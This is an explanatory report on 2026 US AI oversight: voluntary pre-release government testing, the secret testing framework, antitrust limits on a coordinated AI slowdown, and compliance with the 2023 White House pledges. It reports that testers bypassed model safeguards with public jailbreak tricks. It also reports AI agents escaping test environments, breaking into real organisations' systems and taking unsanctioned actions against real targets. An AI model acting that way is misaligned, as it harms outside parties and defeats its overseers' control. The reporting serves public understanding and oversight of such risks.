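The order counts the 30 days back from the day the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", who get early access to strengthen their defences. News reports usually describe the 30 days as coming before public release, which may be later. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* notes that an earlier plan would have given officials 90 days.

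A bad test result doesn't by itself stop a release, because the order states that it authorises no compulsory licence or clearance for new models. Officials who find something alarming have to persuade the developer to wait, though they may have other powers. Earlier in 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

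### What two joint tests found

The British and American institutes published their first joint test, of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in November 2024. They examined the model's skills in biology, hacking and software development, along with its safeguards. In the 40 American hacking exercises, the model had to find and exploit weaknesses in practice systems. It succeeded in 32.5 percent of them, compared with 35 percent for the best model they compared it with, a difference of one exercise.

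The safeguards did worse. The American testers got around them in most cases with tricks that were already public, and the model answered questions it should have refused. The British testers also got around them routinely.

A month later the institutes reported on OpenAI's o1, which solved 45 percent of the American hacking exercises, compared with 35 percent for the best comparison model. It also solved three cryptography problems that none of the other models could.

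Both models are long obsolete, but the reports show how much this kind of testing can establish. Officials can learn from a score of 45 percent that a model is better at hacking than its predecessors, but not whether it is safe to release, because nobody had agreed beforehand what score would be too high. The reports were also less useful because they came out after the models were already on sale, so they could inform customers but not warn them in advance.

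### The order and the runaway agents

In early May 2026, a day before the three new agreements, the *New York Times* reported that the administration was considering a mandatory review of new models. SecureWorld says Anthropic's Mythos model prompted this. Trump then postponed a signing ceremony because he worried that such a policy would weaken America's technological lead. He signed the voluntary version less than two weeks later, on 2 June, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

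In June, administration officials also told CAISSI to pause its public reports on models while they put the order into effect, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

A series of accidents then made testing itself look dangerous. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. By the first week of August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed such intrusions. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, and its researchers traced the trouble back to early May, when agents were evaluating an unreleased model. In Meta's case, an outside testing firm had misconfigured the test environment, and it said Anthropic's incident was of the same type.

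AISI also had an accident. Between 25 and 28 July, agents it was testing took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during 122 attempts at two hacking challenges. The actions failed and caused no known harm, according to the technical paper quoted by the programmer Willison (2026). Nolan reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, though AISI traced all 19 to a few connected behaviours. The researchers still didn't fully understand why the agents went from the test to real targets.

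AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute gives models internet access and switches off some safety filters during testing. These conditions help testers find out what a model can do, but they also make an accident more likely. AISI is now building tighter network controls and real-time monitoring. To its credit, it publicly disclosed its mistake within about a week.

The OpenAI case also shows a gap in the American framework. The damage came from work on a model that OpenAI had not released, but under the framework the government asks for versions that are nearly ready for launch. A test in the last 30 days before release comes too late to prevent an accident during development. The reported limits on employees' access during the review would help a little, but a company may use a model internally for months before the review starts.

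### A framework the public can't read

The administration finished the framework on time at the start of August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials briefed a larger group of companies, including Meta and Nvidia.

The order classified the hacking benchmark and the threshold at which a model counts as covered. It did not classify the framework, which outside observers had expected to read. But Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that officials planned to give the details only to participating companies. One official argued that the government did not need to broadcast something just because it was unclassified. The framework was still secret more than a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI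 models remains hidden*.

Most of what is known comes from unnamed people who attended the briefings. Nolan reports that the framework covers closed models (those whose developers keep the underlying files private) that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security. One of her sources said officials had not clearly defined either condition. The framework does not appear to cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, including the Chinese models that worry Washington most.

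Smaller American companies worry about the exclusion because customers may come to prefer models that look government-approved, and a company that releases open-weight models may have no way to get that approval. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that firms that officials didn't brief also had to decide, without knowing the terms, whether to join.

People who usually disagree about regulation have criticized the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stricter federal rules, objected that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". The Cato Institute (2026), which generally opposes regulation, complained that outsiders would not learn the criteria, the identity of the trusted partners or the reasoning behind any result. Representative Lori Trahan, who has proposed a law on frontier AI, wants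 a civilian agency, rather than the national security agencies, to do the work openly.

Agencies have good reasons to keep some information about the tests secret. If the benchmark became public, developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. A detailed account of a model's hacking skills could help criminals exploit the same weaknesses before anyone fixes them, and it could reveal a company's plans to its rivals. These reasons apply to the test questions and detailed results, but not to a rule about which companies may take part. The 2024 reports included overall scores and safeguard failures but not the test materials, so the agencies could probably release more than they do.

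Secrecy also weakens the channel's effect on competition. A developer in a stag hunt needs to trust its rivals, but it learns nothing about them from a test whose result only the government sees. It may not know whether they submitted a model at all. INPO also keeps its inspections secret, but the nuclear regulator can shut down a plant. The officials who see the test results under the June order have no such power.

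### Who tests first

The order left open whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner, and this became a practical problem in September. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Anthropic said that the model was available only to a group of US organisations for now and that it was working with the US government to widen access.

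The reason became clearer two weeks later, when *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (Koopman, 2026) reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates US policy on computer security. A senior official said that Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared their models with allies, and also gave a simpler reason: "Because they're American companies".

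The first reason makes sense for a model that can find weaknesses in software. If American officials see it first, they can start repairing their own systems before anybody else learns what it can do. But AISI has more money for testing than CAISI, and a weakness in widely used software puts both countries at risk. Delaying the British test could mean a dangerous ability is found later.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had not received Anthropic's model but said it still had strong relationships with all frontier developers. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

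The dispute seems to have been short. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), the *Telegraph* reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its request and that developers could again give Britain early access. Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately confirmed the report. Two days earlier, Trump's new AI task force had announced that developers must send the government incident reports when their models cause security problems.

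AISI lost access to Mythos 5.1 because a friendly government intervened, and there is no sign that Anthropic was trying to hide a bad result. Most discussions of voluntary testing focus on the risk that a company will pull out to gain an advantage over its rivals. Anthropic seems to have been willing to provide access, but it had to satisfy two governments, one of which had far more power over it.

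### Whom CAISSI answers to

CAISI's own independence came into question in November. Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials cited in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The centre had no permanent leader and was being run by the head of its parent institute. The government had hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August.

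Critics fear that political appointees will soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, and a better-funded centre might run better tests but still be unable to publish the most important results.

The Associated Press contrasts this with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls, shares the results and sets national standards. A carmaker can't prevent a bad result by withdrawing its cooperation. CAISI has to ask developers for access to their models, and it needs their help to test them properly. OpenAI has lobbied for the centre to get more money and support, which suggests it finds the testing useful. But it would be a concern if CAISI came to rely on the companies it tests to defend its budget.

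### Is voluntary access good enough?

Supporters of the voluntary approach can point to its quick start. The United States had agreements with two leading developers within a year of announcing its institute, while Congress still has not passed a law on frontier AI. Officials can also change the terms as the technology changes, as they did in renegotiating the 2024 agreements. Government testers gain experience with the best models, which few people outside the companies have. A company may also share more with a partner than with an enforcer. A developer would probably be reluctant to give an unfriendly regulator a copy of its model without safeguards. The June order offers protection for trade secrets in return for access.

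Some lawyers doubt the obvious objection to voluntary testing, that a company can leave whenever it likes. Mondaq's analysis suggests that taking part may be close to compulsory, because a developer that refuses risks its reputation and closer scrutiny from national security officials. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) similarly stresses how much official machinery the order creates for a formally voluntary arrangement.

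But if companies can't really refuse, the arrangement has some of the drawbacks of a licence without the usual protections, such as published criteria and a right to appeal. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls it a "de facto licensing regime" devised behind closed doors. Defenders can reply that the order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing, which protects companies from a formal ban, but officials could still press them to delay a release.

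A developer has little to lose by taking part in voluntary testing if the results stay secret and the release goes ahead on schedule. It is much less clear what a developer would do if testers found a serious danger a week before launch and a rival was about to release a similar model. Voluntary testing has not yet faced a case that hard. Government testers may be better at detecting problems than the imaginary inspector in the prisoner's dilemma, but the June order does not let them impose fines. Bad publicity could serve as the penalty instead, but only if the public learned of the result.

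Keeping testing voluntary and publishing a short summary of each test would fix part of this problem by letting rivals and customers see who had submitted a model and what the testers found, without revealing the test questions. A legal duty to submit models would keep companies from withdrawing, but it would do little about political interference, since the same officials would control the tests. Private auditors could check the government's findings. In early December, the White House announced that leading developers would hire such auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

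One advantage of government testing over cooperation among the companies is that each developer deals separately with the agency, so rivals don't need to exchange secrets or agree on release dates and have little opportunity to collude. Regulatory capture is a greater risk. Three of the largest developers commented on the draft of a framework that their smaller competitors still can't read.

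## Competition law and the 2026 talks on slowing AI development

To slow down together, AI companies would have to make promises to one another instead of dealing separately with an agency. Competition law (antitrust law in the US) restricts what rivals may promise. In September 2026 the leaders of four of the largest AI companies publicly supported a coordinated slowdown, and six days later some of their customers sued.

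### From a staff statement to a lawsuit

By June, Anthropic had raised the idea of a slowdown in an essay about AI systems that could one day design their own successors. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that the company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In July, high-ranking employees of several developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research.

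Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan on 12 September and gave two reasons for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and OpenAI's runaway agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet. He wanted companies to take long enough to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he didn't want companies to stop training models.

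Anthropic would first act alone, giving such evaluators nearly the same access as an employee. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. Amodei knew that an agreement between companies was legally awkward, so he wanted the US government to mediate the talks, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

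Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly responded favourably the same day. Altman welcomed the idea of consistent federal safety requirements but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work.

The lawsuit followed on 18 September, in a federal court in northern California. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the four named plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and they want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that competition makes companies improve their products quickly, so if the companies agree to slow down, subscribers get less for their money. The plaintiffs believe the deal began to take shape with the July statement and came together mostly on 12 September, in the essay and the replies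 to it. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or even for an exemption.

To win, the plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies agreed to do something. Altman plainly agreed with Amodei's essay, but that is different from agreeing with Amodei to delay a model. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required antitrust complaints to contain facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behaviour by rivals is not enough. The plaintiffs would also have to show that an agreement harmed subscribers. Altman's remark about not waiting may help them, because a court could take it as a sign that he was willing to start coordinating at once. No ruling had been reported by early December.

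The request for a waiver met immediate resistance. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law. On 15 September he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He was giving his personal opinion (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*) and didn't name Anthropic. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told a Senate hearing that there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption. President Trump dismissed the calls for regulation as part of a "conspiracy", though he signed the Joint Commitment with six companies before the end of the month.

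The companies nevertheless approached both Congress and federal regulators. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes their request as a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond a waiver for conversations. By calling the bid "moat-digging", the administration implied that the leading companies wanted to keep competitors out. No exemption had come into force by early December. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, but it is unclear whether the final bill will contain it.

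### What the law forbids

The central American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that restrain trade. Because it covers only agreements, a company that decides by itself to hold a model back for a year doesn't break it, whatever its reasons.

A price war is a prisoner's dilemma that benefits customers, so the law forbids sellers from agreeing to end it. A pact between AI companies to slow down would also get them out of a prisoner's dilemma. Its supporters think it would benefit the public, but courts often hear the same claim from companies that have stopped competing with each other.

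Judges treat some agreements as illegal in themselves, or "per se", including agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Courts don't ask why the companies made them, because such agreements are so likely to be harmful that examining each one isn't worth the trouble. Judges assess most other agreements under the "rule of reason", looking at the facts and weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

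Limits on output are in the forbidden group because they work like price-fixing. If all the bakers in a town agree to bake half as much bread, the price goes up even if they never discuss prices. Felstead explains that the category covers limits on developing products as well as on making or selling them. A joint pause is, in form, a promise by competitors to stop developing and releasing products. By contrast, developers who share safety test results remain free to choose what to release and when, and may even compete for the better score.

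In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence similar to the one AI companies might offer for an agreement to slow development. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition is good for the public, and judges would not exempt an industry because it believed competition would make its work dangerous.

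Felstead sees some merit in the argument that frontier AI is different because a disaster would mostly harm people who were neither buyers nor sellers. A badly designed bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer, so the difference is mostly in scale. A judge might find the scale persuasive, but a company's lawyers can't count on that.

Companies also have to consider what happens if a court finds their agreement illegal. Suppose the slowdown cost each of ten million subscribers a dollar a month for six months, a total loss of $60 million. Successful private plaintiffs receive three times their damages, so the companies would owe $180 million, and each could be liable for the full amount. State attorneys general can also sue, even if the federal agencies choose not to.

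### Three examples

Suppose a researcher finds a way of phrasing questions that gets her company's model to help with a biological weapon. She suspects it also works on a competitor's model and wants to call someone there to warn them. The warning wouldn't restrict how either company sells its products, and it would make both products safer, so a court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason and find little to object to. The call would be legally riskier if they discussed launch dates, or if the companies agreed that neither would release anything until both had fixed the flaw.

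A researcher's main difficulty may be getting permission to call a counterpart at a rival company. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) reports that the law is too unclear for company lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts directly. Lawyers have to review each case separately, and a busy researcher may decide that asking isn't worth the effort. A start-up may have no antitrust lawyer to ask.

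Suppose five developers agree to run the same biological weapons test on every new model and publish the scores. Customers could then compare models. Courts generally judge common standards under the rule of reason, but established companies have sometimes used safety standards against newcomers. In the 1980s, American makers of steel electrical conduit faced competition from plastic conduit. They recruited new members to the association that wrote the national electrical code, and those members voted at its annual meeting to keep plastic conduit out of the code. The steel companies said plastic was a fire hazard. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the antitrust laws applied to their campaign.

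An AI test could shut out newcomers in the same way if it were very expensive to run or suited only the largest companies' models. What the companies agree to do about a bad score also matters. If each decides for itself, they share only a way of measuring models, but if all five promise not to release a model that fails, they have agreed to keep some products off the market. Many industries have minimum standards of this kind, so the promise might well be lawful, but the lawyers would want to know who chose the pass mark and why.

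The hardest case is an agreement to pause training. Felstead's example is a five-step scheme that the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed.

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops working on it.
3. The other developers receive a warning and stop working on similar models.
4. The developers investigate the danger and reduce it.
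5. Work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds that everyone accepted in advance.

The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk, but also little reason to expect anyone to stop. If they sign a contract with each other, a court may well treat it as an illegal limit on output without hearing the justification. Alternatively, each company could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would run the tests and decide when to pause work. Felstead finds this easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

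An effective pause needs clear promises, a way of checking them and a penalty for breaking them. A plaintiff needs the same things to prove that the companies had an agreement and what its terms were, so designing a pause well also makes it easier to sue the companies over it.

### Routes that already exist

In the commentary *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Miller contends that AI companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. American law offers them several kinds of protection, but none fits a joint slowdown well.

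| Route | What it protects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Business review letter** | Gives some assurance that the Justice Department won't sue over a described plan | Slow, and no shield against private or state lawsuits |
| **National Cooperative Research and Production Act** | Secures the rule of reason for joint research and can remove triple damages | Needs a formal venture |
| **Petitioning the government** | Protects joint requests for laws or official action | Doesn't cover what companies agree to do themselves |
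| **Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act** | Gives a defence against federal and state antitrust claims | The government has to sponsor and approve it |

A company that wants a business review letter describes its plan to the Justice Department, which replies by saying whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Just Security notes that both often take months. Companies designing a common test could probably wait that long, but a researcher with an urgent warning couldn't.

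Congress passed the cooperative research law in 1984 to encourage American companies to pool their research. Partners who notify the Justice Department and the FTC of a joint venture within 90 days owe only actual damages if they later lose a lawsuit, which in the example above would be $60 million instead of $180 million. That could suit a joint laboratory for safety research. The law is much less useful to researchers who want to exchange quick warnings without a contract, and it would do little for a pause because Congress wrote it for companies that do research together.

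In 1961 the Supreme Court held that a group of railroads had not violated the Sherman Act by campaigning together for laws that would hurt trucking companies. The right to petition likewise allows AI companies to lobby together for a compulsory slowdown, even one that would benefit them commercially. The July statement looks like protected petitioning because it is a request to the government. The protection ends when companies begin to carry out the slowdown among themselves without waiting for the government to answer.

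The Defense Production Act, the Cold War law that the Biden administration planned to use for safety reporting, also allows voluntary agreements between competitors. A federal agency convenes the companies and supervises their meetings. The attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose. Companies that follow the agreement have a defence if somebody sues them. The government used this procedure in 2020 to coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic. An agreement to produce something more slowly would be a new use of the procedure, and would need the approval of an administration that has accused the companies of trying to shield themselves from competition.

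Informal approval from officials doesn't exempt companies from competition law. In the 1930s, major American oil companies bought up surplus gasoline to support its price, and told the court that the government had known about it and encouraged them. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had specified how the government could approve such conduct and the companies hadn't obtained that approval. AI companies therefore can't assume that the Joint Commitment protects everything they do in its name.

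### How rivals share information now

The Frontier Model Forum already gives frontier developers a standing channel for discussing safety with each other. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the industry body in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their models and safeguards, about threats such as theft or tampering, and about abilities that could cause large-scale harm.

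The channel still operates, but within narrow limits. No start-ups belong to the Forum, and neither does SpaceXAI, although Musk supports a coordinated slowdown. No law requires members to share anything, and no regulator backs the Forum the way the nuclear regulator backs INPO's inspectors.

Antitrust fears further restrict the Frontier Model Forum, according to its executive director, Chris Meserole. He testified about distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one to copy its abilities. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all disclosed large distillation campaigns by Chinese companies. Each American developer sees only part of a campaign, such as a few suspicious accounts, but together they could recognise the pattern sooner. Meserole said members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it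 at all.

Computer security had the same problem a decade earlier. The Justice Department and the FTC found in 2014 that some companies were reluctant to warn their competitors about cyberattacks because their lawyers had advised against it. The agencies announced that antitrust law should not prevent legitimate warnings, but enough doubt remained that Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in December 2015. Under that law, private companies do not violate federal antitrust law by exchanging information about cyber threats or helping each other deal with them. The law doesn't allow them to fix prices or exchange information about customers and future business plans.

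The legal basis for this second channel is insecure. The law lapsed for several weeks in the autumn of 2025, and a stopgap keeps its protections in place only until 11 December 2026, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections to 2035. AI companies can use the law to share information about ordinary cyberattacks, but Just Security considers it too narrow for many of the new dangers. It would probably not cover the researcher whose model helped with a biological weapon.

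### New safe harbors

The agencies or Congress could create an antitrust safe harbor, a rule that states in advance which dealings between competitors are acceptable. The agencies issued general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in late 2024. On 23 February 2026, they opened a public inquiry into what should replace the guidelines.

Several respondents, including RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, asked for guidance on AI security. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group at George Mason University, proposed judging a collaboration by whether it is likely to hurt consumers by restricting output, coordinating prices, excluding competitors or suppressing innovation. Shared warnings would easily pass this test, but a joint slowdown would have trouble because it deliberately restricts output and holds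 back innovation. Felstead would like new guidelines to go further and describe when a pause would be judged under the rule of reason.

The old guidelines would have given little protection to a slowdown by all the leading developers. Under them, the agencies would normally not challenge a research partnership if at least three other independent groups were doing comparable research. If every frontier developer joins an agreement, there may be no such groups outside it. But the agreement is much less effective if a developer stays out, as Amodei acknowledges in his plan.

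The agencies had issued no guidance on AI security when Just Security's article appeared in August. Even with guidance, customers and states could still sue the companies, and only legislation can prevent that. On 23 July, seven weeks before Amodei's essay, one senator and one representative from each party introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act.

The bill lists six dangers, including theft or distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran; help with weapons of mass destruction; serious risks to infrastructure; and the loss of people's ability to oversee AI or switch it off. It would let competitors share information about these dangers, help each other address them, and even coordinate delays in developing or releasing a model. A US exemption would not bind competition authorities in other countries, but it would remove much of the legal risk in the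 US.

The sponsors, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks among them, included several safeguards. A company that was sued would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only to address a listed danger. It would need internal controls to limit the use of its competitors' information for other purposes. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before starting a joint delay, and the department could ask a court to stop conduct that was likely to make the danger worse.

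The word "exclusively" could cause trouble because a developer that pauses training also saves a lot of money on computing and may welcome the chance to catch up with a rival. If a plaintiff could defeat the defence by finding one email about such benefits, companies might be almost as nervous as before. If courts were more forgiving, the safeguard would be somewhat weaker.

### The case for a safe harbor

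The best argument for a safe harbor is that legal doubt stops cooperation that nearly everybody would consider useful. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often say in private that their lawyers' antitrust concerns are a main reason they don't collaborate more. The harm may be substantial. Meserole testified that American models were once 12 to 18 months ahead of foreign ones, and that distillation has helped shrink that lead to 4 to 6 months. Competitors gain nothing worth protecting when American companies are afraid to tell each other which accounts are copying their models.

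The uncertainty also weakens government testing. Suppose several developers are willing to give officials 90 days with a new model instead of the 30 in Trump's June order, but each fears losing customers if it does so alone. They could all agree to allow 90 days, but the agreement would delay their products and so resemble an output limit. An agreement to let officials examine models earlier in development would raise the same problem. Earlier access might have helped with the agents that escaped during OpenAI's tests.

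The Just Security article comes from people at the Law Reform Institute, which developed its own proposal in 2025 and advised the bill's sponsors. Much of the article's evidence is what companies and their employees say about themselves. Antitrust law is a convenient excuse for a company that doesn't want to help its competitors. The article concedes that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also be obstacles. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without an exemption, which suggests that companies can cooperate when they want to.

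The cybersecurity precedent is better evidence, because government agencies found the same reluctance in an industry with less at stake in the argument. But the 2015 law protects exchanges of information and assistance, and sets no precedent for letting competitors delay their products together, which is the most controversial part of the new bill.

### The case against

Opponents can object to a coordinated slowdown even if they think Amodei is sincere. He wrote that it would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage. A cartel gives its members the same security, because none of them has to worry about being overtaken. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. The company was also preparing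 to sell shares to the public. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself at all.

Ferguson objects to combining the two requests because new regulations could keep newcomers out, and an exemption could then let the established companies stop competing with each other. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the exemption request "a ruse".

Joint safety work has an unhappy precedent. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the main American carmakers of using a cooperative research programme to delay equipment that would reduce air pollution. None of them had to fear that a competitor would introduce a cleaner car first. The companies settled without admitting guilt. If AI developers agreed on how much safety work was enough, they might similarly remove the pressure to outdo one another on safety, and their customers would find it hard to tell.

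Most antitrust specialists seem to prefer official guidance to an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects unsigned answers from experts across the political spectrum. The most common view was that existing law can handle genuine safety cooperation but that companies would benefit from guidance. Several experts suggested business review letters. One asked for prompt replies, and another doubted that today's agencies would do the job well. One who favoured guidance warned against letting the agencies trade competition for safety, because advocates of other worthy causes would soon ask for the same treatment. At least one was open to a formal exemption.

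The opponents have the stronger case on shared warnings and common tests. Both are probably lawful already, and clear guidance with quick answers would resolve most of the remaining fear. The threat of private lawsuits is a reason for a narrow law modelled on the one from 2015, but hardly for a broad exemption.

A joint slowdown is harder, because guidance can't protect it from lawsuits and the companies have an obvious interest in its terms. Felstead points to a cleaner solution, in which Congress would require developers to stop when a model reaches a specified level of danger. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, so the antitrust problem would mostly disappear. Elected officials would set the limit, and a company that ignored it would face a penalty. One of the Chamber's experts also preferred direct regulation, arguing that the major developers had shown they would not avoid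 these dangers by themselves. Such rules would not satisfy Ferguson, who distrusts the companies' requests for regulation too.

Amodei has since moved in this direction. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, place evaluators inside the companies, and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. Anthropic has started to follow parts of the outline voluntarily. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company has also delayed some of its training. A company doesn't need a waiver to take such steps alone, but its competitors are free to carry on.

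## Safety pledges made to the White House in 2023 and 2026

Leading AI companies made a common set of safety promises to the Biden administration in 2023 and another to President Trump in 2026. Such pledges raise fewer antitrust problems than a joint slowdown, because each company still decides when to release a model. But neither set carries a penalty for breaking it. Researchers have looked for evidence that companies kept the first set. The second is too new to judge, because its earliest deadlines fall at the end of December 2026.

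### The 2023 commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made safety pledges to the White House in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. Their eight pledges covered four broad subjects.

- **Testing.** Companies would have both employees and outsiders attack their models to look for dangers, such as help with weapons or hacking.
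- **Information sharing.** They would tell governments and one another about dangerous abilities and about attempts to get around safeguards.
- **Security.** They would protect their unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who steals them run it. They would also reward outsiders who reported flaws.
- **Social risks and public trust.** They would help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models could and couldn't do, study harms such as bias and loss of privacy, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

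The July version applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model then available, so the pledge did not cover a company's next model if it only matched GPT-4. The September version applied to any model more powerful than the signatory's own best one.

The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations covered the same ground. When Trump revoked Biden's AI order, he left the pledges alone.

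### Did the companies keep their promises?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories. The White House had worded the promises loosely, so the researchers turned them into 30 yes-or-no questions. For the promise to protect model weights, for example, they asked whether the company describes how it secures the weights, whether it has a programme to detect disloyal insiders, and whether it limits access to the staff who need it.

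Two researchers separately answered every question for every company, using only what the companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 answers and settled the rest with their co-authors.

The average company got credit for about 53 percent of the questions. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple came last with 13 percent, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off date. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores and averaged 74 percent, compared with about 40 percent for the other ten companies.

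Membership may have helped, since the Forum publishes guidance on this kind of commitment. But all six members had signed in the first round, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices suited the promises better. If so, those companies were partly pledging to do what they already did.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven scored zero, and the average was 17 percent. The study also gives an average of 22.9 percent, which is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none scored full marks. Companies averaged 34 percent on rewarding people who report flaws, which is surprisingly low because such rewards work only if people know about them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through their 2024 testing agreements. No company got credit for helping citizens understand the technology.

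Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated sound and images, with an average of 92 percent, but those that made no tools for generating either got full marks automatically. The eight companies that made such tools averaged 84 percent.

### What a score based on public disclosure can show

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its promise, though it may have done so privately. Only one of the eight promises was about publishing information, and describing security in too much detail may help a thief. Still, a few companies described their precautions in general terms, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

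The scores can also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The researchers relied on companies' own accounts, so they couldn't catch a company that described good practices and then ignored them.

It is even harder to tell what the companies would have done without the pledge. Every company got credit for reporting its models' capabilities, which companies do anyway to sell their models. The study is good evidence of how much companies disclose, but much weaker evidence that the pledge made anyone safer.

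A company can also earn a high total despite a serious failure. OpenAI scored 83 percent, but one of the five questions it failed was whether it had shown that its trust and safety teams had enough resources or authority. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the *New York Times* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The employees who gave those warnings may not have belonged to the teams in the study.

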